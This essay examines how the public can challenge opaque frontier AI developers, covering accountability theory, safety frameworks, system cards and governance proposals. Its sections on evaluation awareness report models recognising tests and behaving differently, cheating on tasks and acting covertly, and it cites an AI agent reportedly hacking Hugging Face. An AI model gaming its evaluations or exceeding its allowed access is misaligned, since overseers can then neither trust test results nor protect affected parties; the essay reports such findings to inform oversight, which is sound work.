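# Opaque frontier AI and the public's ability to challenge it

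## What it takes to challenge a frontier AI developer

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can write prose and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Their developers, the companies that train them, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, but few can see how they work or how the companies make decisions. The public's ability to challenge a developer depends on what outsiders can find out and whether an institution with power over the company will hear their complaints.

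California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. Few companies can afford to train one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Of the notable models released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so for people anywhere else, the company that developed the model is usually based in another country.

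### The decisions that reach outsiders

Developers build a model in stages, and at each stage they make choices that affect people outside the company. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, while software adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output. The people who pick the data decide whose books and photographs to include. Their choices also shape what the model learns. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning about biological threats.

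The developer then post-trains the model by rewarding some answers and penalising others, and may later add filters that block certain requests. These steps largely determine what the model refuses to do. The developer also chooses when to release the model, to whom and in what form. The form can matter most, because a developer that lets people download the weights cannot recall them. Choices about use within the company are the hardest to see from outside. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and outsiders know little about how staff test those systems or what they use them for.

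### An opaque model and an opaque institution

A model or an institution is opaque when outsiders cannot learn or understand how it reaches its results. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to help write a complaint to a landlord, and the chatbot declines. The tenant changes two words and gets the letter. Quite possibly nobody, including the developer's own engineers, can explain why. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, because a model spreads information across billions or trillions of numbers. Techniques for examining a model's internal workings rely on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

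Now suppose the chatbot helped with such letters all spring but refuses every one in autumn. Somebody at the company probably changed a rule and knows why. The tenant cannot find out who changed it, for what reason, or whether a colleague objected. Public bodies can be just as opaque, for instance when a regulator will not say whether it is investigating a company.

The remedy depends on the cause. The company could explain the autumn refusals immediately by publishing a memo, but it cannot explain the two-word puzzle because its own researchers do not have an explanation.

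### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, where people use the word to praise an organisation for behaving well.

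The definition yields three conditions:

1. Information. The actor tells the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, why.
2. Debate. The forum can question the actor, both about whether the information is adequate and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. Judgment. The forum can approve or condemn the conduct, and consequences may follow.

The actor must face possible consequences, or it has merely provided information. Bovens counts bad publicity and resignations as consequences, as well as fines. Consequences can also come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

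These conditions provide a common test for very different cases, such as a lawsuit, a letter from a state official and an email that a company never answers. In each case, one can ask what the outsiders learned, who could question the developer, and what consequences the developer could have faced. Bovens had public officials in mind, but extending the test to private companies is fairly safe, since his definition allows organisations as actors and does not require the forum to be the actor's boss. It also allows self-imposed obligations. A developer's voluntary promise can therefore start an accountability relationship, provided that some forum can then question the developer about it and judge the answer.

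Bovens also describes a practical obstacle, the "problem of many hands". Many people contribute to decisions in a large organisation, and an outsider can seldom work out who contributed what. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself to account, so someone challenging a developer need not find the engineer or manager who made the mistake.

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, adds that the parties must agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standard. The World Bank, for example, answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect, so defenders who call it accountable and critics who call it unaccountable can both be right. A developer that reports faithfully to its investors is in much the same position. Lechterman also warns that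 accountability can only check conduct against an existing standard and cannot produce one where people still disagree.

### Neighbouring terms

Transparency means that outsiders can see something, such as a document, a dataset or some code. Bovens treats it as a precondition of accountability but not as accountability itself, because nobody in particular has to examine what is disclosed. Explanation means that outsiders receive reasons they can follow, which transparency does not guarantee. Lechterman reports that when the discussion site Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

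Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe contestability as a property of governance systems that permit public challenge and respond to it. In their view, it depends on people's capacity to organise, a separation of powers and independent sources of information. By "public stakeholders" they mean people and groups outside a company who are affected by its products, depend on them or have an interest in how the company deploys them. A system can have accountability with very little contestability. If a regulator questions a developer in private and fines it, the process meets all three of Bovens's conditions for accountability, even though the people affected had no way to start it and may never have heard of it. Contestability also covers more than past conduct, since people may want to challenge a rule itself as well as a breach of it.

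### One person's appeal and a group's challenge

In an individual appeal, one affected person asks a body to review one decision. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on automated decisions by US government agencies, uses "contestability" in this narrower sense, to mean a person's right to know why the government is making a decision and an opportunity to challenge it. The US Constitution requires this across much of government. At the workshop that led to the article, a woman with severe physical disabilities described how hard it was to challenge the Idaho agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, after the agency automated its assessment of people's needs. The article's recommendations describe notice as a prerequisite, because people cannot contest a decision if they do not know that a person or program has made it.

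A collective challenge comes from a group and can target a rule, policy or practice. Cohen and Suzor give the example of robodebt, an unlawful Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. Individual complaints to the department helped expose the scheme, along with a whistleblower, press coverage, social media campaigns, class actions, an ombudsman and several Senate inquiries. A royal commission later examined it.

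Individuals cannot appeal most of the developers' decisions described above. A user whose account a developer has closed can ask for a review. But when a company chooses its training data or uses an unreleased model internally, it notifies nobody and makes no decision about a particular person that they could appeal. Challenging these decisions falls to groups, which have few formal ways to do it. Cohen and Suzor find that the review procedures of digital platforms, and the laws that strengthen them, centre on individual complaints.

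### What an outsider can read

Three kinds of document carry most of the public information about frontier models and their risks.

A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks contain if-then commitments. For example, a developer may commit to adding particular security measures and monitoring if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in where they set their thresholds. Each developer writes its own and can revise it, so outsiders judge a release against a standard the developer chose for itself.

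A system card describes a particular model's abilities and risks, the tests the developer ran before release, and the safeguards in place. The developer writes this too, and it knows much more than it publishes, including what went into the training data and which safety problems came up during development. An independent audit, in which an outside party checks whether the developer does what its framework or the law requires, could narrow that gap. As of early 2026, no standard form of such an audit existed, which Bengio and colleagues give as one reason outside assessments of compliance were scarce.

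Both developers and victims write incident reports, which describe something that went wrong. The reports that California requires from developers go to a state office and are exempt from the state's public records law. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) joined other states in a letter to OpenAI about one of its AI agents, which had spent days hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter relied in part on an interim technical report by Hugging Face, which gave the officials a rare account that OpenAI had not written. When a model causes harm that is diffuse or that nobody notices, no victim has both the server logs and the skill to read them.

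### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Northlake promises in its safety framework that an outside team will test a model's safeguards before release if the model can break into a defended computer network unaided. Northlake then releases a new model whose system card lists high scores on hacking tests but doesn't mention an outside team. An association of small hospitals, whose networks are easy targets, believes Northlake has broken its promise.

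The association first has to know several things:

- which version of the framework applied on the day of release (California allows a developer 30 days to publish a material change, so the version on the website may be out of date)
- whether the model really crossed the threshold, when the public evidence is a summary of tests that Northlake designed and ran
- whether an outside team did test the safeguards, and when.

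The challenger then has to prove its case, which is harder. An outside test may have taken place even if the system card doesn't mention one. A model that scores high on hacking exercises may still be unable to break into a defended network unaided, and Northlake may say that "defended" meant something stricter than the hospitals assume. The people who wrote the sentence and the people who hold the full results all work at Northlake.

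Finally, the association needs a forum. California law requires Northlake to give the public a way to contact it, but not to reply. A journalist can question and embarrass the company, which meets Bovens's conditions in a weak form, but cannot compel it to hand over its test records. A court could, but Cohen and Suzor point out that claimants need a clear cause of action, proof of causation and, in some jurisdictions, a concrete injury. The association would struggle to meet these requirements because no one has yet broken into a hospital. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty, so the association can ask for a suit but cannot ensure one.

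A public official may also hold a developer to a standard that the developer did not write. In the Hugging Face affair, the coalition of states asserted that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Those laws apply regardless of what is in a safety framework. The hospitals would still have to persuade an official to take up their case.

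A real accusation took much the same course in February 2026, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with an ability to work independently over long periods, which this model lacked. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and said that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The dispute therefore depended on the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written and on a property of the model that OpenAI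 itself could measure only indirectly. The office of the California Attorney General, the only official able to seek the penalty, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

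## Conceptual analysis of which opacity disclosure can cure

A tenant whose chatbot rejects one wording of a letter has a different problem from a tenant whose chatbot company has quietly changed a rule. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, sorted such problems by tracing the opacity of machine learning to three sources: companies and states keep their methods secret, most people cannot read code, and the models work at a scale that even people who read code cannot follow. According to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell held that each source needs its own remedy. Rost extends the scheme from algorithms to the institutions that oversee them.

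### A secret formula

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity to remedy, because a court or legislature can order the holder to disclose the information. The standard example is COMPAS, a statistical tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges and parole boards in several US states consult it. The score is based on 137 questions, including whether a parent ever went to prison (Walmsley 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*). Its developer, Equivant, treats the calculation as a trade secret.

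In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores, but it required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from letting a score decide a sentence. The court could not check the method. Rost points out that the obstacle was purely legal, since anyone with statistical training could assess the formula if the company released it. Researchers also found that the formula predicted reoffending barely better than untrained volunteers did.

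Publication would let a defence lawyer check the arithmetic and see how much a parent's prison record counted, but it would not settle whether the tool is fair. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Walmsley explains that making such errors equally common in both groups may mean ignoring other patterns in the data. Somebody therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and disclosure can inform that decision by showing people the options.

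Disclosure can also change how people behave. Walmsley gives the example of job applicants who learn that screening software favours the word "Oxford" and can then hide it in white text on their CVs.

### Code that few can read and models that nobody can

When a system is opaque because people lack technical literacy, the remedy is teaching or translation. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) borrows a distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information that its audience cannot use, and effective transparency, where the audience can use it. An organisation can even hide a fact by releasing so many files that nobody finds it.

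In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk worries about who will translate AI systems for the public. Government officials often do not understand the technology they use, so they hire outside experts, frequently from the firms that built the systems. Those experts choose what to simplify and what to leave out. The public learns more than it would under total secrecy, but it comes to depend on people who have their own interests and whom it has no established way to hold to account.

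According to Tran (2026) in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, experts can't understand the largest models either, and even full access to the weights may not help them. Explanation software offers substitutes for that understanding. Some programs build a simpler model that imitates the original but loses much of the detail. Others score how much each input contributed to an output, but different methods can give conflicting scores for the same output.

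Tran therefore turns to procedures that don't require understanding how a system works, using drug regulation as an example. Regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials and monitor side effects afterwards, without fully knowing how each drug works. Outside tests and audits could do the same for AI, provided a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That condition is harder to rely on for AI than for drugs, because some AI models can detect that they are being tested.

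### Thirty-six ratings

Rost's study, published in April 2026, asks at what point disclosure stops working. It compares six arrangements, ordered by how far the abilities of the AI exceed those of its overseers. One of them, the inspection regime of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), does not govern AI at all. Rost includes it because people so often propose it as a template. Six questions, drawn from political theory, apply to each arrangement:

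- Legitimacy: do the people in charge justify their decisions in terms that those bound by them could reasonably accept?
- Accountability: do Bovens's three conditions hold, before an independent forum?
- Corrigibility: can someone outside correct or halt the system?
- Non-domination: can the people affected effectively challenge decisions?
- Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it well?
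- Resilience: does the arrangement keep working under stress, without hanging on any single part?

An arrangement rates "strong" if working institutions meet the requirement, "adequate" if only minor gaps remain, "strained" if closing the gaps requires reform, and "failing" if nothing meets the core of the requirement.

| Criterion | Algorithmic sentencing, US states | US medical device regime | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections (analogy) | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary company commitments |
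|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
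| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Sentencing tools are partly open to challenge. Defendants cannot inspect the formula, and no regular forum holds the company accountable for its errors, but courts and states have restricted or withdrawn such tools without much difficulty.

The device regime does best. By early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, and it can recall any of them. It also lets manufacturers agree a range of future changes in advance, so an updated device needs another review only if it falls outside that range. The regime's one weak mark is for resilience, because of staff cuts of about 15% and weaker monitoring after devices go on sale.

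The UK institute tests frontier models before release. It is rated "adequate" for accountability because it publishes evaluations and Parliament can question it. It fails on corrigibility because developers grant it access voluntarily and it cannot stop a release.

Under the voluntary commitments, the companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results. Rost calls this self-referential opacity. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, in ways that some critics saw as a retreat, no outside body could require it to justify the changes.

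Rost derives six kinds of opacity from these cases and asks whether disclosure is enough to cure each one. Disclosure is enough for trade secrets. It helps only partly where a regulator has more devices than it can review, or where technical committees turn a legal word such as "fairness" into an engineering standard out of public view. It is not enough for the other three kinds. Inspectors can count centrifuges but have no equivalent way to count an AI model's abilities, a model may game its tests, and a company that supervises itself has no overseer to receive the information.

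One person devised the scheme's criteria and gave all 36 ratings, and the evidence for each kind of opacity comes mainly from a single case. A larger problem, which Rost concedes, is that the most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions around them. Ordering the cases by the age of the institution would fit the ratings about as well as ordering them by capability. Excluding the nuclear analogy, the number of strained or failing ratings is 3 for sentencing, 1 for devices, 3 for the EU, 4 for the UK institute and 6 for the voluntary commitments. Without the voluntary commitments, there is hardly any trend. The device regime handles more sophisticated technology than the courts do but shows less strain, which suggests that statutory powers and long practice matter a great deal.

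Two of the ratings for voluntary commitments also seem wrong, with the one for corrigibility too lenient and the one for accountability too harsh. The corrigibility rating depends on whether anyone outside has the power to correct the system. The commitments give no one that power, so "failing" would fit better than "strained", and Rost allows that a reviewer could say so. On accountability, the study finds that no body can impose consequences, but in California that had stopped being true in January 2026, when fines for breaking a safety framework took effect. The self-referential problem is smaller there but remains, because the companies still write the frameworks.

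### When a model recognises the test

Researchers can check by experiment whether models game their tests, so the claim that they do does not depend on anyone's ratings. The COMPAS formula stays the same when a lawyer reads it, but a system card reports how a model behaved during testing, which may differ from how it behaves in use. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of tests and 10% of real jobs because it recognises the tests. Even if the developer published every test transcript, the public would learn only the 1% figure.

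Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

It is well established that models can often tell when they are being tested. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), frontier models sorted transcripts into tests and real use better than chance, though not as well as people. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones based on each model's internal activity. It scored above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chinese models, which had shown almost no such awareness, came close to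 American ones within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). They included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

Rost treats recognising a test and adjusting to it as a single finding, with a detection rate of around 80%. Later work separates the two. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested did change how often a model acted covertly.

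Two experiments from November 2026 help explain the disagreement. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Agents did not behave significantly differently when told they were in an evaluation, but they behaved much better when also given a correct description of what it measured, and much worse when the description was wrong.

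*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher who writes as peralice (2026), reports the other experiment, which used a task on which models tend to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. Cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The two experiments' results are compatible, though, because the added sentence revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured.

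The evidence also conflicts on which way an outsider should correct the figures in a system card. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, suggests that tests can instead make models look safer than they are. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models showed suspicion that they were being tested in 19% of single-response episodes and 6% of continuous-control episodes. Three models with public weights acted unsafely less often when they were suspicious (for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in 24% of suspicious episodes against 39% of the others). But suspicion did not reliably make models cautious. One model poured a liquid after reasoning that it was in a simulation where the right answer might be to refuse.

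The problem has already deprived the public of one outside opinion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

Still, Rost's flat "no" to disclosure seems too strong. More test scores would not help, but other information might. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because OpenAI has records of real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. It is less certain that the method works as well on a model that developed this behavior on its own. Both approaches need access that developers control, and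 a law could require developers to give a qualified tester this access without requiring publication.

### Whether people are owed an explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether institutions owe people an explanation at all. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers dispute whether that amounts to a right to explanation, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes.

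Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanation whatever the statute says. The right protects an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to make one's case to decision-makers and to adapt one's conduct to their rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people did not choose to join. Such institutions owe people rule-based explanations of what caused a decision and what justifies it, and Vredenburgh maintains that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

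In March 2025 the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for posts supporting terrorist groups. Pamuk writes that 1,400 visas were reported revoked within about six weeks. The students received neither the evidence nor the grounds for the decision. A student who does not know which post counted against them cannot argue that an official misread it.

A chatbot company fits Vredenburgh's description less well than a government department does, because an unhappy user can usually go elsewhere. That changes once the department runs on the company's model. Seth Lazar's argument may reach further, since it concerns the public as a whole. *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a notice from the philosophy research group MINT, summarizes his argument as saying that power that governs people must be open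 to public knowledge and challenge, and that opaque computer systems may make that impossible. On this view, a company that sets rules for hundreds of millions of users might owe the public an account even if no single user has suffered much. That would depend mainly on whether setting those rules counts as governing.

The main critics, Karlan and Kugelberg, deny that there is any such general right. Their *No right to an explanation* (2025) rejects it in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions, which Vredenburgh wants to secure. According to MINT's notice *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly aimed. The feasibility objection is strong against demands to trace one output through a very large model, since nobody can yet do that reliably.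 It is much weaker in the visa cases, where officials could have named the post and the rule without examining the model.

Pamuk accepts that governments owe explanations but doubts that the usual kinds give people much power. One popular kind tells people what to change to get a different result. A child protection algorithm might tell parents to move house or seek mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents know what to do, but they cannot question the advice and can hardly refuse it, so the explanation has increased the state's power over them. A fuller account of the model may not help much either. If the parents learn that their postcode and shopping habits raised the score, they know what caused the decision but still have no reason to think it right.

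Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole by explaining why it exists, what it optimises, how well its makers trained it for that purpose, and who gains and loses from it. Much of this can be explained even when the model itself is opaque. A frontier developer that cannot explain why its model gave a particular answer can still explain why it chose a particular safety threshold and who would be harmed if that threshold were too high.

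### Challenging a decision without understanding it

Walmsley tentatively proposes that being able to contest a decision can stand in for understanding it, since a person can show that a decision is wrong or unfair without knowing how it was made. It is fairly easy to be honest about what a system is for and what it can do, but explaining how it works internally is hard, and with machine learning it may be impossible.

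A human could review the output and treat it as one piece of evidence among others. Designers could collect users' judgments of fairness while building the system, and use successful challenges to train it to avoid similar errors. Walmsley acknowledges that human reviewers are slow and have biases of their own. Walmsley also notes that feedback works for a music service because the listener and the service both want better recommendations, whereas a defendant and the state want different things. A defendant would presumably always call the score too high.

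ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS shows the idea working. Using people's scores and a record of who went on to reoffend, ProPublica compared error rates between groups without seeing the formula. Its findings became central to the public case against the tool, and several jurisdictions restricted or dropped risk scores after similar criticism. The method suits collective challenges better than individual appeals. Walmsley notes that bias against a group shows up in statistics, while officials can usually find a plausible reason for a decision about one person.

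The idea fails when outsiders have no independent record to compare with the decision. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports on audits in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, the investigator linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no indication of which way those choices went or how much they changed.

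That is a fair challenge to the document, and it required no knowledge of how the model works, but it cannot show that Anthropic's safety assessment is wrong. ProPublica could check predictions against what people later did, but cheema has no comparable record of what Mythos 5.2 does when it does not recognise a test. Outsiders with access to a model can run new tests, as peralice did with Fable 5.2, but the model may recognise those too.

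## Political theory of what public challenge requires

When cheema pointed out a gap in Anthropic's system card, the company did not have to reply. Political theorists have long asked what makes people in power answer such complaints, usually with governments in mind. Several hold that, besides voting and public discussion, people need ways to challenge those in power.

In *Polyarchy* (1971), the American political scientist Robert Dahl judged a political system partly by how far rivals can challenge the people in office. Voting rights alone do not ensure this, because a state can give every adult a vote and still allow only one candidate. A government that could lose the next election has a reason to respond to voters long before election day.

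The philosopher Philip Pettit was more concerned with challenges outside elections. He thought citizens who believe a decision does not serve the public interest should be able to contest it, for instance before a court or an ombudsman. In his view, people who cannot contest the power over them are dominated, even if their rulers happen to be kind. Voting cannot replace the ability to contest decisions, because a majority may overlook a harm that falls on a few. For example, almost everyone has an interest in speaking their own language, but most voters may not notice a threat to the language of a small minority.

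The public does not elect the directors of a frontier AI developer, so Dahl's main safeguard is missing and Pettit's matters more. Cohen and Suzor draw on both theorists to set out three conditions for challenging an AI company: people can organise, power is divided, and information comes from more than one source. They present these conditions as a starting point for experiments and support them with cases from social media, labour disputes and government.

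### The ability to organise

A company can easily ignore one user who objects to a change in its chatbot's rules. A group can share the cost of lawyers and technical advice, and its members get better at dealing with institutions through practice. But people first have to discover that they share a problem, which is hard when each user sees only their own conversations with the chatbot.

Cohen and Suzor are most concerned that groups lack formal ways to bring a challenge. Courts may assess each person's loss separately, which makes it expensive to sue over a small harm to millions of people. The likely damages are low, so lawyers have little reason to take the case. Companies also promise users very little in their terms of service.

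The remaining option is informal pressure. Technology companies invite civil society groups onto advisory councils, but members complain that the companies seldom respond, and groups often need a personal contact or a public scandal to make progress. The #freethenipple campaign used petitions, virtual sit-ins, street protests and celebrity supporters to oppose social media bans on images of women's nipples, but won only incremental changes to the rules.

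Cohen and Suzor would have groups help write the rules as well as complain about breaches. One idea is the data cooperative, whose members pool their rights over their data and bargain with developers about its use. Its leverage depends on developers needing the members' permission, which is doubtful for data the developers have already collected. Australia and Canada have passed laws to make large platforms bargain with news publishers, but these are a flawed precedent because they mainly settle disputes between companies.

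Existing bodies could also change their procedures. Industry has long dominated the committees that write technical standards, and the EU relies on such committees to fill in the details of its AI Act. These committees could let members compete for the chair and publish dissenting opinions. They should also let any group that meets objective criteria take part without an invitation.

### Divided power

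In government, separation of powers means that different bodies make, carry out and judge the law. This stops any of them from acting unchecked and makes their disagreements public. Many technology companies have concentrated power instead. For eight years, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick held shares with extra votes, controlled three board seats and had wide powers as chief executive. After a series of scandals peaked in 2017, the board reduced his control.

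Cohen and Suzor want companies to adopt John Braithwaite's idea of many partly independent people who check one another, rather than copy the three branches of government. In a drug company, for example, a production manager might need the chief executive's signature to overrule a bad result from quality control. An AI developer could apply the same rule when a safety tester objects to a release. Customers can also check companies. A government department that buys a model can write public commitments into the contract, and the law could let public interest groups enforce them.

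People can do this work only if the company cannot easily get rid of them. Google dismantled an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after it changed owners. At Axon, which makes Tasers, members of the ethics board resigned en masse because the company had not consulted them about Taser-equipped drones for schools. Cohen and Suzor suggest protecting whistleblowers and creating legally protected posts, as the EU has done for data protection officers.

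### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI divided power more elaborately than most companies. It began as a nonprofit, and when it needed money for computing and staff, it set up a business with a cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the business so that directors with a public mission could overrule people trying to make money.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It said he had not been candid enough and gave almost no other explanation. Investors objected and staff threatened to resign. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and attributed it mainly to a "breakdown in trust".

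The board formally had the final say, but employees and investors, especially Microsoft, could make its decision unworkable. Cohen and Suzor find the design flawed because a body that can simply remove the people it oversees has no formal incentive to explain why. Without clear reasons, the dismissal looked arbitrary to outsiders.

In *We need to democratize AI*, written within days of the crisis, Landemore and Tasioulas argue that the board gave way so easily because it lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. Four directors had made a momentous decision and were not accountable to anyone for it. Landemore and Tasioulas propose making AI companies answer to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question, discuss it and reach a conclusion.

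The two explanations are compatible, since a board that had given good reasons would also have looked more legitimate. It is less clear that an assembly would have done better. The staff had leverage because the company could not run without them, and the investors because it needed their money. An assembly would have had neither source of leverage. It might have won over some employees by explaining itself well, but the board might have done that too.

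The crisis also shows that a challenge can succeed without involving the public. Employees and investors challenged the board and won within days, but people outside the company never learned enough to judge whether they deserved to win.

### Information from outside the company

The third condition comes from Dahl as well as Pettit. If one party controls all the important information about a policy, nobody else can properly evaluate it. Transparency may not solve this problem, because a company that chooses what to publish also influences what people examine. Several platforms have kept public archives of political advertisements since 2018, and Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that the contents of the archives affected what journalists covered during elections. Platforms have also blocked researchers who tried to collect data themselves.

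They accept that outsiders will always depend partly on a company's records. Financial auditors use the work of a firm's internal auditors, and central banks use commercial banks' models in stress tests. They want to make such records harder to manipulate. For AI audits, they propose that auditors sell no other services to the companies they check, that companies change auditors periodically, and that audit reports be public.

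Another proposal is a public system for reporting incidents, where users could describe what went wrong. Turkopticon, a website where workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk warn each other about bad jobs, shows how such a system can also help people organise. Frontier models may behave differently in tests than in real use, and outsiders lack a record of real use. Users' reports could also partly supply that record, though they would miss any harm that users do not notice.

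Cohen and Suzor also suggest something like a freedom of information law for companies. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a conditional right to platform data for studying risks to society. A company could still refuse a request to protect a trade secret, but its grounds would be public and open to challenge. Random audits could check whether the company was applying them honestly.

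### Several channels at once

Australia's robodebt scheme ended because all three conditions for public challenge were met. A whistleblower prompted the first press coverage, which gave the public information the government had not released. Social media campaigns and class actions let people who had received separate debt notices challenge them together. The ombudsman and the Senate committees could question the department because they were independent of it.

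We cannot tell from this case which of these channels was essential, because all of them were operating. Robodebt was also easier to challenge than most decisions about frontier models. People who received a demand for money knew they had been affected, and an ombudsman and parliament already oversaw the department. People who suspect a developer released a model too early have no such notice to show each other and no ombudsman to complain to.

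### Consultations run by the companies

Since 2023, developers have offered the public a different kind of influence by asking for people's views on how models should behave. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a scale for judging how much power a company gives up when it does this. They use the example of rules on how far an AI model may try to persuade people:

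- L0: The company writes the rules itself.
- L1: A public process makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes.
- L2: The public process writes the rules. They take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them under a procedure it set in advance.
- L3: The company cannot veto the rules if they are feasible and within the agreed scope.
- L4: The process also starts automatically, for example whenever the company is about to deploy a new model.
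- L5: Public bodies, which check one another, also decide when and how such processes take place.

Anthropic's 2023 exercise is unusually well documented. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers kept the statements that did well in both main opinion groups and rewrote them as a constitution, a list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow.

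About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small research models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories that Anthropic measured.

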